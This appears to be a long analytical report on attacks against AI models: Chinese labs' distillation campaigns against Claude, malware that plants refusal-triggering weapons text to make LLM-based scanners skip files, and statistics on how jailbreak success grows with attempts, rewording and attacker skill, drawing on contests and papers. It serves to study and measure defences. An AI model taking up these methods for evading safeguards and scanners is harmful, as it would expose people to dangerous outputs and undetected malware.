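Anthropic has published figures for individual companies, and blames seven laboratories based in China for campaigns it has disrupted since February 2026. The table shows the five whose figures are easiest to compare. Each daily average is the total divided by the number of days, assuming that the campaigns dated "May to July" ran for all three months.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
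|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or about 850 per account. That is within the range estimated above for all jailbreak attempts on ChatGPT, which was one to forty million a day. The comparison is loose because much of what Alibaba asked for was ordinary programming work. But Alibaba added an instruction to each request meant to make Claude write out the reasoning Anthropic tries to withhold, which is similar to a jailbreak.

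Extraction also combines volume with skill. One laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to get at Claude's reasoning. Claude's safeguards stopped the vast majority, but the laboratory needed only one technique that worked, and it built a larger campaign on the few that did.

Safeguards sometimes pushed the copiers to other models. Zhipu tried to extract hacking abilities from Fable, but gave up when the model's strict filters spoiled the results. Its employees moved to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, where they judged the safeguards weaker.

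*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, is the main official source on the Chinese state's involvement. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and state that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed or paid them. The companies also had an obvious commercial motive, because copying a rival's model is cheaper than developing one as good.

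The advisory dates DeepSeek's extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of the models DeepSeek copied includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Either the dates or the list must be wrong. This is a reason to treat the advisory's details with caution, but it doesn't cast much doubt on the campaigns themselves, which Anthropic describes from its own records.

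These campaigns seem best counted as commercial copying that the Chinese government probably tolerates. They still matter for states because a copied model comes without the original's safeguards. The copying shows no sign of ending. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026), which labels the story a rumour, relays a report in The Information that Chinese developers have moved on to Google's newest models and that Google is banning suspicious accounts.

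### Attacks on an opponent's AI

Public evidence is thinnest for attempts to make another party's AI system fail. The most instructive cases involve AI tools that scan suspicious files for malware. SiliconANGLE reports that some of TeamPCP's malware contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons, probably aimed at scanners built on language models. A model trained to refuse such requests may refuse to process the whole file, leaving the malicious code unexamined.

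This is an indirect prompt injection that exploits a safeguard. It may work better against models that refuse dangerous subjects more reliably, unless the scanner is designed to treat a refusal as a warning and send the file to a person. An attacker can write the text once and put it in every copy of the malware. The idea dates back to at least 2025, when Google Threat Intelligence Group found a publicly available hacking tool with built-in prompts meant to get it past AI security systems. The tool was already in use against real targets.

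TeamPCP is a criminal group, but the same scanners check states' malware, and spies have at least as much reason to want their files ignored. A developer that looks for jailbreaks in its users' chats would miss the attacker and see only a security company submitting a strange file.

States also show signs of interest in military AI. GTG-20006 stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. It recovered the product's design, parts list and suppliers, as well as details of an unannounced product. Anthropic noticed that the group was particularly interested in software for drone control and AI vision systems. Knowing how such a system works would help someone deceive it, but it would help equally with copying the drone or cutting off its suppliers. This was espionage against an opponent's AI, and how the group meant to use the results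 is unknown.

### Detection bias

All of these reports count only the activity that providers catch and can attribute, so they probably overrepresent careless groups. In a hypothetical case, a provider that caught eight of the ten state groups using its chatbot carelessly, and one of the ten using it carefully, would report nine groups, eight of them careless. The crude pretexts in Google's reports are therefore weak evidence that states are generally crude.

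Some of the groups that got caught were careless. The Iranian group that posed as a student pasted in a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt its campaign. The Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers to hide their location from Anthropic, but repeatedly mentioned in conversation where they were and which institution they worked for. Luck and outside help can also matter in catching such groups. Anthropic found the Central African operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group of investigators who follow Russian activity abroad.

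Careful groups can avoid AI providers by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. UNC6508, a group with alleged links to China that has spied on medical and military research, is suspected of running such models inside cloud systems it had broken into, where no AI company would see its prompts. APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used malware against Ukraine that requested its commands from an open-weight Chinese model through Hugging Face, probably with stolen credentials. Poisoned training data would be even harder to notice because it involves no account.

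A provider can see the activity and still attribute it wrongly. A group using a stolen key looks, at first, like the customer the key belongs to. Anthropic says that skill is no longer a clue to a state's involvement, because AI lets small groups run campaigns that once needed a team of specialists. In one ambiguous case, GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in the city of Changsha, targeted roughly fifty organisations and found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. They also collected material that matched the interests of state intelligence, but two of them were undergraduates, and all of the group's hands-on intrusions were against victims inside China. Anthropic calls the campaign espionage but names no sponsor.

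A simple count of state-linked users of Claude could also overstate deliberate misuse by foreign officials. Moonshot AI secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as its own model's. One of those customers, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. DeepSeek did much the same with requests from someone working with data from an agency tied to Russia's defence ministry. Neither user knew they were using an American model, but both could have been counted as foreign officials misusing Claude.

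The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse, so its reports probably make the average state user look more impressive than it is. Ars Technica describes Google's report as a self-assessment in which the company appears as both victim and hero. Selecting notable cases has the opposite effect to the bias towards careless groups, and readers can't tell from the reports which effect is larger.

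Evidence from victims can help because it doesn't depend on what an AI company notices. Ukraine's national cyber-response team, CERT-UA, reported the APT28 malware. Google also identified it, although the model behind it was an open one that didn't belong to Google.

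## How does the chance of a failure grow with the number of attempts?

Suppose that each attempt to jailbreak a model succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

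1 − (1 − p)^n

The expected number of successes is np. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses np to turn a failure rate measured in tests into a number of failures in use. This number is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one success. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one in a million chance of a harmful answer. It puts the chance of at least one harmful answer a day at about 1, but that is np. The formula for at least one success gives 63%, because an average of one a day includes days with two or three and days with none.

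The table compares an imaginary crowd with an imaginary team of specialists. Its last row changes one assumption about the crowd, which the next part explains.

| Attacker | Chance per try | Tries | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| Skilled team | 1 in 20 | 50 | 2.5 | 92% |
| Crowd with only 1,000 distinct prompts | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1% |

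The team is 5,000 times as likely as the crowd to succeed on each try, but the crowd tries 20,000 times as often, so it is more likely to succeed at least once. When the chance of success per try, p, is small, the chance of at least one success in n tries is close to 1 − e^(−np), which depends only on the product of n and p. Doubling the attackers' skill therefore has the same effect as doubling their attempts. We can't tell from the formula alone whether numbers or skill matter more, because that depends on how real attempts differ from it.

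The formula also shows that if n independent attempts all fail, p could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate all n would fail 5% of the time. Anthropic's testers found no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, which is compatible with a rate of about one in 66,000. At that rate, a million similar attempts would produce about 15 universal jailbreaks.

### Copied prompts

Suppose that the crowd's million attempts contain only 1,000 distinct prompts, each pasted 1,000 times, and that a given prompt always gets the same result. If each distinct prompt has a 0.00001 chance of working, the chance that any of them works is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000, or about 1%. The expected number of successes is still ten, because expected values add up whether or not the attempts are independent. But copying makes failures rarer and larger, since about 99 times out of 100 no prompt works, and the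 other time a prompt works for all 1,000 people who paste it.

Real chatbots can respond differently to the same request because they choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small models that anyone can download. At temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. At temperature 1, with 10,000 answers sampled for each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For another model, Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

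A hundred attempts can be enough to show that a failure becomes more likely with repetition. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old model. An AI judge found no harmful answers when they made each request once. When they made each request 100 times, half of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

The chance for a crowd of copiers therefore lies between 1% and 99.995%. Rewording seems to help an attacker much more than repetition does. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) compared 500 repeats of an unchanged request with 500 slightly altered versions of it. On three leading models of the time, the altered versions succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests. At temperature zero, repeating the same text barely helped.

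Researchers can also mistake copies for new attempts. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a count of tries is meaningful only if they are "genuinely different attempts", which requires some randomness in the prompt or in the system that receives it. They found that one of their own experiments had no randomness in either, so its hundred tries per request were one try repeated, and they ran everything again.

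The design of a defence affects how much an attacker gains from repetition. Zhang and colleagues made 100 tries at each of 100 forbidden tasks against two defences for the model Gemma-2-9B. In the first defence, the model judges the request while writing its answer, so it makes a new judgement on every try. This stopped 99.8% of tries, but at least one try succeeded on 12 of the tasks. The second defence, a separate classifier, stopped only 95.6% of tries, but the successes were limited to 10 tasks.

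For the classifier, with p = 4.4% and 100 tries at each task, the simple formula predicts at least one success on about 99 of the 100 tasks. Only ten tasks had one, because the successes were concentrated on a few easy tasks.

### Unequal targets and power laws

Hughes and colleagues had already seen the effect of unequal targets on a larger scale. In late 2024 they tested an automated attack on 159 harmful requests, making small random changes to each request until one version worked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form, 41% within 100 altered versions and 78% within 10,000. If every request had been equally hard, a 41% success rate within 100 versions would have risen to 99.5% within 1,000.

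The results roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Here ASR is the share of requests that the attack has broken after N tries, and a and b are constants for each model. When the ASR is high, the left side is close to the share of requests still unbroken. Claude's figures for 100 and 10,000 tries give a b of about 0.28, so ten times as many tries cut the left side roughly in half.

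The power law is odd because the basic formula doesn't contain one. For any single request, the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked the individual requests in the same data and found that each one followed the exponential curve, and that the power law appeared only in the average.

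A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the requests differ in difficulty, with values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share that survives k tries is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

After 9 tries, 10% of the requests still haven't succeeded, and after 99 tries, 1% haven't. If every request had a 50% chance of succeeding on each try, which is the same average, only 0.2% would be left after 9 tries. When difficulty varies, the easy requests succeed first, so the ones left for later tries are increasingly hard.

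More generally, most of the requests that survive k tries have a chance p of success per try below about 1/k. If the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the share with p below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b), which gives the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this condition on the density is sufficient and, under mild assumptions, necessary. It also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception. Its share of surviving requests fell faster than any power law, and it had no group of very hard requests, since the attack broke every one.

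Researchers in 2026 questioned whether the power law is exact. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, attacked small open models up to 10,000 times per request. The exponent, which a power law would keep constant, rose from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 at several hundred. Biroli attributes this to there being fewer extremely hard requests than a power law requires, so the attack speeds up as tries increase. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, reported that prompt injection can change the growth from polynomial to exponential. Biroli suspects that small test sets produce such a change, because once only one request is left unbroken, the curve follows the exponential for that request.

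The dispute matters most when extrapolating from thousands of tries to millions. Over shorter ranges, predictions work well if they account for some requests being harder to jailbreak than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A naive method was off by 12 points because it assumed that any request that had failed 100 times would never succeed.

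Feng and colleagues also found that an attack that does better on the first try can do worse over many tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write attacks did better at first than random changes to the letters of a request. The random changes overtook it by the 15th try, and after 1,000 tries they had broken 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. The trained model was apparently very effective on some requests but almost never worked on others. Another trained model, built to vary its strategies, broke almost all the requests, so random changes aren't always the better attack over many tries.

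All of these curves depend on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues scored an attack that translates requests into less common languages. It succeeded 96% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted, but 2.7% when an AI judge had to rate the answer as specific and convincing. One model had often only translated the request back into English, which counted as a success under the first method.

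Mistakes by the judge also add up over many tries. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, then after 10,000 tries it is almost certain to report a jailbreak even if the model never failed. Hughes and colleagues guarded against this by checking every flagged answer by hand. Biroli used automated judges, and a human audit of one model's answers found that only 14% of those the main judge flagged were harmful. Biroli's curve kept its shape under a stricter judge, but its absolute values are unreliable.

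### Forecasting failures that no test has found

A developer's test set may contain a thousand requests, while a popular chatbot receives billions of messages a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to close that gap. For each test request they estimated the probability of a harmful answer, even if the model had refused every time they asked. If n requests have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

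1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Most of the risk often comes from the few largest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues concentrated on those. They converted each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that one request in n exceeds. Extending the line gives an estimate of the riskiest request in a much larger set. For example, a test of 1,000 requests can predict the riskiest of 100,000.

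The main experiments concerned instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That margin is wide, but still good enough to distinguish a failure that will probably happen this week from one that may never happen.

The forecasts assume that the requests in use resemble those in the test and that attackers don't adapt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that a forecast tends to be too low if the model later receives a rare kind of input that the test set lacked. This weakness is serious for attacks by states, because a sample of ordinary jailbreaks wouldn't include the trigger for a backdoor that a state had planted in the training data.

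### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

The best public data on attack volume come from a contest that Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers sponsored the contest. Participants used Gray Swan's website to try to make AI agents break their rules while doing simulated jobs, such as that of a clerk with access to patients' records.

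*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and every model failed repeatedly, across all the behaviours tested. (The paper's own average success rate is 12.7%, because it divides successes by user sessions, which could contain several attempts.)

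Participants broke every combination of model and scenario at least once, but they made so many attempts that this would be likely even if each one rarely succeeded. If they had spread their attempts evenly, each combination would have received about 1,900. At that volume, a success rate of only 0.5% per attempt would give a better than 90% chance of breaking every combination. The result is therefore strong evidence that none of these models, all since superseded, could withstand thousands of determined attempts, but weak evidence about how they would have done against ten.

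We can't infer an ordinary person's success rate from the contest. Its participants averaged about 900 attempts each, far more than most chatbot users ever make. They were competing for $171,800 in prizes, according to Gray Swan (2025), and many had practice. Gray Swan's *agent red teaming* page also lists $100 prizes for the first 50 newcomers to succeed, so there were beginners too.

Participants also chose their targets. Some prizes depended on the number of successful breaks, which gave people a reason to concentrate on weak models and reuse a trick wherever it worked. Both habits would raise the average success rate. Gray Swan could help separate the effect of volume from that of skill by publishing success rates by participants' experience and number of previous attempts.

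The contest provides better evidence about what happens after someone has found a good attack. The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With a single try, the attacks worked on 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and with ten tries they worked on nearly all of them for most models. One template, with only the harmful task swapped, worked on 58% of behaviours for one version of Gemini. The high rates are unsurprising because these were the best attacks from a very large pool, but anyone who copied them would have started with a much better chance than the contest's average of 3.4%.

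### Limits, bans and patches

The formula assumes that p stays the same across attempts. But the developer can notice a large number of attempts and respond by limiting how fast an account can send requests, banning it, or patching the weakness.

Bans hurt crude attackers more than skilled ones. Suppose that every failed attempt carries a 1% risk of a ban, so an account lasts for about 100 attempts. A crude attacker with a one in 100,000 chance of success per try then has only about a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding before the ban, and would need about 10,000 accounts to make a million tries. The skilled team's chance of succeeding within 50 tries falls only from 92% to about 80%.

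Banning accounts works only when a few accounts make many attempts. If a million people try once each, banning them afterwards prevents none of those attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is still 99.995%. An attacker with thousands of accounts, such as a company that copies models, is partly protected from bans in the same way.

The 1% risk is an invented figure, and developers publish too little about bans for outsiders to estimate the real one. But experiments that allow 10,000 tries at one harmful request probably exaggerate what a single customer could do, because monitoring should detect that kind of traffic.

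Patching also works against a crowd, because it lowers p for everyone. Developers can patch before a disaster happens. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers track the highest probability of a harmful answer in live traffic and use it to forecast how much longer a model can run before the risk becomes too high.

Sharing a working prompt raises p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Hughes and colleagues found that a prompt that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time. At that rate, 1,000 people who each paste it once would get about 200 harmful answers, and a person who pastes it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one. If 1,000 people a day copy the prompt and the developer takes ten days to patch it, they would get about 2,000 harmful answers. By comparison, a million independent tries, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, would produce about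 ten.

A jailbreak also stops working sooner when people share it, as happened to the most copied prompts of 2023. If a team makes 50 attempts and shares none of them, its jailbreak may keep working long after the one shared by the crowd has stopped.

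## How much does the attacker's skill add?

The success rates above for the imaginary crowd and specialists were invented. Real ones are hard to get because skill has no natural unit. Researchers instead measure the hours an expert needs to break a model, the money a break costs, or the attacker's ability relative to the target's. These measures can give quite different impressions of the same model.

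### Expert hours

A team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tries to break AI companies' safeguards with the companies' cooperation. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the team has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. An expert broke one model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack, which worked on 98% of requests for help with biological misuse. Breaking the safeguards of another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new attack, which worked on 89%.

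The expert time required therefore rose about fortyfold, and skill also mattered more. Almost anyone can copy a public trick, but the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the second one.

This compares two models, and other comparisons show gaps nearly as large even when no time has passed. The institute's experts needed about five hours to break one model on biology, but 10 minutes to break the same model on other harmful requests. An open-weight model took them 20 minutes. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the institute's work, gives about 30 minutes for one company's latest model and five hours for another's. The skill an attacker needs depends heavily on which model they choose and what they ask it for.

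Davies attributes these differences to how much companies invest in defending particular topics. Greater capability alone doesn't seem to make models much safer. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with how well they resisted selected attacks from the Gray Swan contest. GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

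The time needed to jailbreak a model is a "pretty rough metric", as Davies says. The published times come from only a few models, and the testers keep getting better at jailbreaking. If the same team needs 40 times as long after six more months of practice, the safeguards may have improved by more than a factor of 40.

In Anthropic's first contest, 183 people tried to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a single one that would make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one. It first estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours, but its paper on the contest gives an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the guarded version was a prototype that refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

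In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one with a universal jailbreak, and the company paid them a total of $55,000. Later contests tested four successive designs of the classifiers. There, an attack counted as a high-risk break if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, and a universal jailbreak had to work on all eight.

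| Contest | Effort | High-risk breaks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contest, prototype | 183 people, about 4,700 hours | Not comparable | 0 |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours, over 300,000 exchanges | Not comparable | 1 |
| Older classifiers | 695,000 attempts | 13 | 4 |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 attempts | 2 | 1 |
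| Two-stage version | 569,000 attempts | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 attempts, about 1,700 hours | 1 | 0 |

The production version has the lowest rate of high-risk breaks, but the number of breaks is small. If it had been as easy to break as the older classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk breaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The absence of a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence, because at the old rate there would be none about a third of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the prizes between rounds.

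The two-stage version is the most informative about skill. Contestants competing for prize money found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts working outside the contest did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The footnote doesn't give their hours or attempts, so the experts may have had an advantage in volume as well as skill, though the contestants had also made many attempts without success.

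### Money

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has tried to estimate what jailbreaks cost. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks against four companies' flagship models in the summer of 2026. They started with 67 building blocks, most adapted from public sources. Software combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced tester put together 500 more by hand.

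An attack counted as universal if it got usable answers to at least 75% of the harmful requests in any one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped the attacks that did badly.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
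|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

FAR.AI describes the effect of expertise as roughly tenfold. The expert made half as many attacks, so the effect per attack was larger, about 12 times for Grok and 26 times for Gemini. The comparison isolates skill unusually well because both sets of attacks used the same parts and were fixed in number, but it covers only one expert.

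The expert mainly knew which building blocks to leave out, and didn't discover new kinds of weakness. Across the two models and five domains, the expert and the random attacks did well in nearly the same places (a rank correlation of 0.93).

The $58 that FAR.AI reports for Grok 4.5 is the average cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain. The full results contain no universal jailbreak of the model in biology, by either method, although FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $58 was enough to get harmful information out of it in every domain. The announcement gives a cost of $24 for cyber alone.

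The $24 figure is FAR.AI's spending divided by the number of jailbreaks it found, some of which were near-copies of each other. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding and confirming a single jailbreak, with an allowance for near-copies. By that method, cyber was the most expensive of the four domains in which FAR.AI jailbroke Grok, at $206, and chemical weapons were the cheapest, at $102. Gemini's costs ranged from $307 to $581. The models ranked the same under both methods, but the $24 figure alone is misleading about both the price and the weakest domain.

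The $14,000 is a lower bound. When every attack fails, the method takes the highest plausible success rate from the 3/n rule in the previous section and calculates what a search would cost at that rate. The figure therefore depends on how much FAR.AI tested as well as on how strong the safeguards are. If FAR.AI had run twice as many attacks and they had all failed, the figure would have roughly doubled. The "hundredfold" gap between models compares a price for one with a lower bound for the other.

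All the dollar figures cover only the queries. They are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they leave out the wages of the people who built it, so the price of a "$58 jailbreak" excludes the cost of much of the skill involved. Even with the toolkit, an attacker who skipped the cheap first screening and gave every attack the full test would pay about five to eleven times as much.

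FAR.AI acknowledges most of the study's other limits. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were correct. Their automated judge rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks in a sample that people had labelled. Most importantly, every attack was fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies because these cost much more to run, though they note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore good evidence that these models resist someone who patiently copies public tricks, but much weaker evidence that they resist a specialist. Five days after the announcement, FAR.AI's chief executive co-wrote *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), which says that researchers consistently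 find ways around frontier developers' safeguards.

### Attackers who adapt

Models can score much lower against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 on how well they resist two sets of fixed jailbreaks and one adaptive attack. Scores fell from about 95 on the fixed sets to 20 on the adaptive attack for Gemini 3, from at least 97 to 23 for Grok 4, from at least 97 to 75 for GPT-5, and from more than 99 to 96 for Claude 4.5. Someone who saw only the fixed scores would think the four models were about equally safe.

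In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but most failed more than 90% of the time against the tailored attacks. One defence that had let through 2% of a standard set of attacks let through 96% of the new ones. The most resistant of the four stand-alone filters failed 71% of the time.

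The researchers, who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, set no tight limit on computing power. They tested whether each defence could be broken and deliberately didn't study how hard it was to break. Their results therefore show what skilled people can do with ample resources, but not how much the skill added per hour or per dollar. Most of the 12 defences were also research proposals or single filters, which are easier targets than the layered systems that guard the best-defended commercial models.

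One result isolates the effect of knowing how a defence works, which a state might know and a hobbyist usually wouldn't. Against a defence that relies partly on a secret test, an automated search succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the humans collectively in 100%. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so the human result reflects both the skill of the best participants and the size of the crowd.

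### The attacker's ability relative to the target

Hours and dollars both depend on who does the work. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using AI models as the attackers, whose ability they could measure with MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test across many subjects. They removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models so that the models would agree to attack, and tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests, using methods that imitate human jailbreakers.

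Success followed an S-shaped curve. To describe it, the researchers converted percentages into log-odds:

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The gap between attacker and target is the attacker's logit score on the exam minus the target's. The attack success rate (ASR) then follows

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

The typical values across targets were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. With those values, an attacker succeeds on 31% of the requests when the target is equally able. An attacker that scores 73% on the exam succeeds on about 72% of the requests against a target that scores 50%. If the two swap scores, the success rate falls to less than 8%.

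Panfilov and colleagues used the curve to forecast how well human jailbreakers will do, treating them as scoring 89.8%. By the formula, such a person would succeed 31% of the time against an equally able model and about 11% of the time against one that scores 95%. They conclude that people will become less effective as models overtake them. That applies to attackers whose ability stays fixed, but people can use the new models too, and the same study found that more capable models make better attackers.

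This seems to contradict the UK AI Security Institute's finding that capability hardly matters. In Panfilov and colleagues' data, a curve based on the target's capability accounted for 83% of the variation in how vulnerable targets were, after they excluded four early Llama models that were much tougher than their exam scores suggested. But Panfilov and colleagues included some very weak models and used attackers less capable than the leading targets, whereas the institute used successful attacks that people had already found in a contest. A more capable model may be good at resisting a less capable attacker, but no better than other models at resisting the best attacks produced by thousands of hours of human effort.

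The four Llama models also fit the institute's explanation. Their developer had apparently put unusual effort into training them to refuse, and they resisted even much more capable attackers. Later Llama models returned to the general trend, so this resistance came from a training choice that the developer then changed.

### Weak safeguards and strong ones

These results suggest that an attacker's skill adds little against weak safeguards but a lot against strong ones. The institute's times fit this well, since a public trick broke one model in 10 minutes while the other required a new attack. The two-stage classifier fits too, because the experts broke it after the contestants had failed. As an example of weak safeguards, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, describes a single attack that people with little skill can reuse on many requests without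 changing it.

FAR.AI's leaderboard appears to show the opposite, since the expert gained most against the weakest models and nothing against the strongest. But an attacker needs only one universal jailbreak. Against Grok 4.5, random attacks produced one about every 16 tries, and the expert's attacks produced one about every 1.3 tries. If all attacks cost the same to test, the expert saved roughly $50 against Grok and about $270 against Gemini. An expert who finds hundreds of jailbreaks for a model gains little if a beginner can also find one, unless the developer is patching them one by one.

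At the strong end, the expert had to choose 500 attacks from a fixed set of parts and couldn't learn from the refusals. That leaves out most of what experts do when they spend seven hours on one model. The leaderboard is therefore a fair test of the pattern at the weak end, but hardly tests it at the strong end.

The pattern also depends on whether gains are measured in percentage points or as ratios. On Panfilov and colleagues' curve, an extra unit of ability always multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6. This raises a success rate of 95% to 99%, 30% to about 71%, and 0.1% to about 0.6%. In percentage points, skill matters most in the middle and very little at either end. But an attacker who can try thousands of times cares about the ratio, since skill and attempts are interchangeable when the chance per try is small. A study that allows each attacker only a few tries can easily miss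 this and make skill look useless against a strong model, even when it cuts the number of attempts needed by more than 80%.

The same jailbreak can also be more useful to a skilled attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two ways of disguising requests and answers from the older classifiers, and found that both made the model less competent. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. A skilled attacker may find a disguise that reduces accuracy less, or recognise which answers are wrong. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, so the skilled attacker's advantage may not last.

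### Why skill is hard to isolate

Experts usually make more attempts as well as better ones. In the contest for Anthropic's production classifiers, participants averaged about 114 attempts an hour. At that pace, an attacker would make about 19 attempts in 10 minutes and about 800 in seven hours, so we can't tell how much of the institute's fortyfold rise in time reflects harder thinking rather than more attempts. FAR.AI's comparison avoids this problem by fixing the number of attacks, but it covers only attacks that never adapt.

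The measured time per jailbreak also depends on whose hours we count. The average of 27 hours for each universal jailbreak of the older classifiers leaves out everyone who gave up. In the public demonstration, all the participants together spent about 3,700 hours to produce one universal jailbreak. The 27-hour figure is closer to what a talented person should expect to spend, and the 3,700-hour figure is closer to what a company has to pay for if it doesn't know in advance who is talented.

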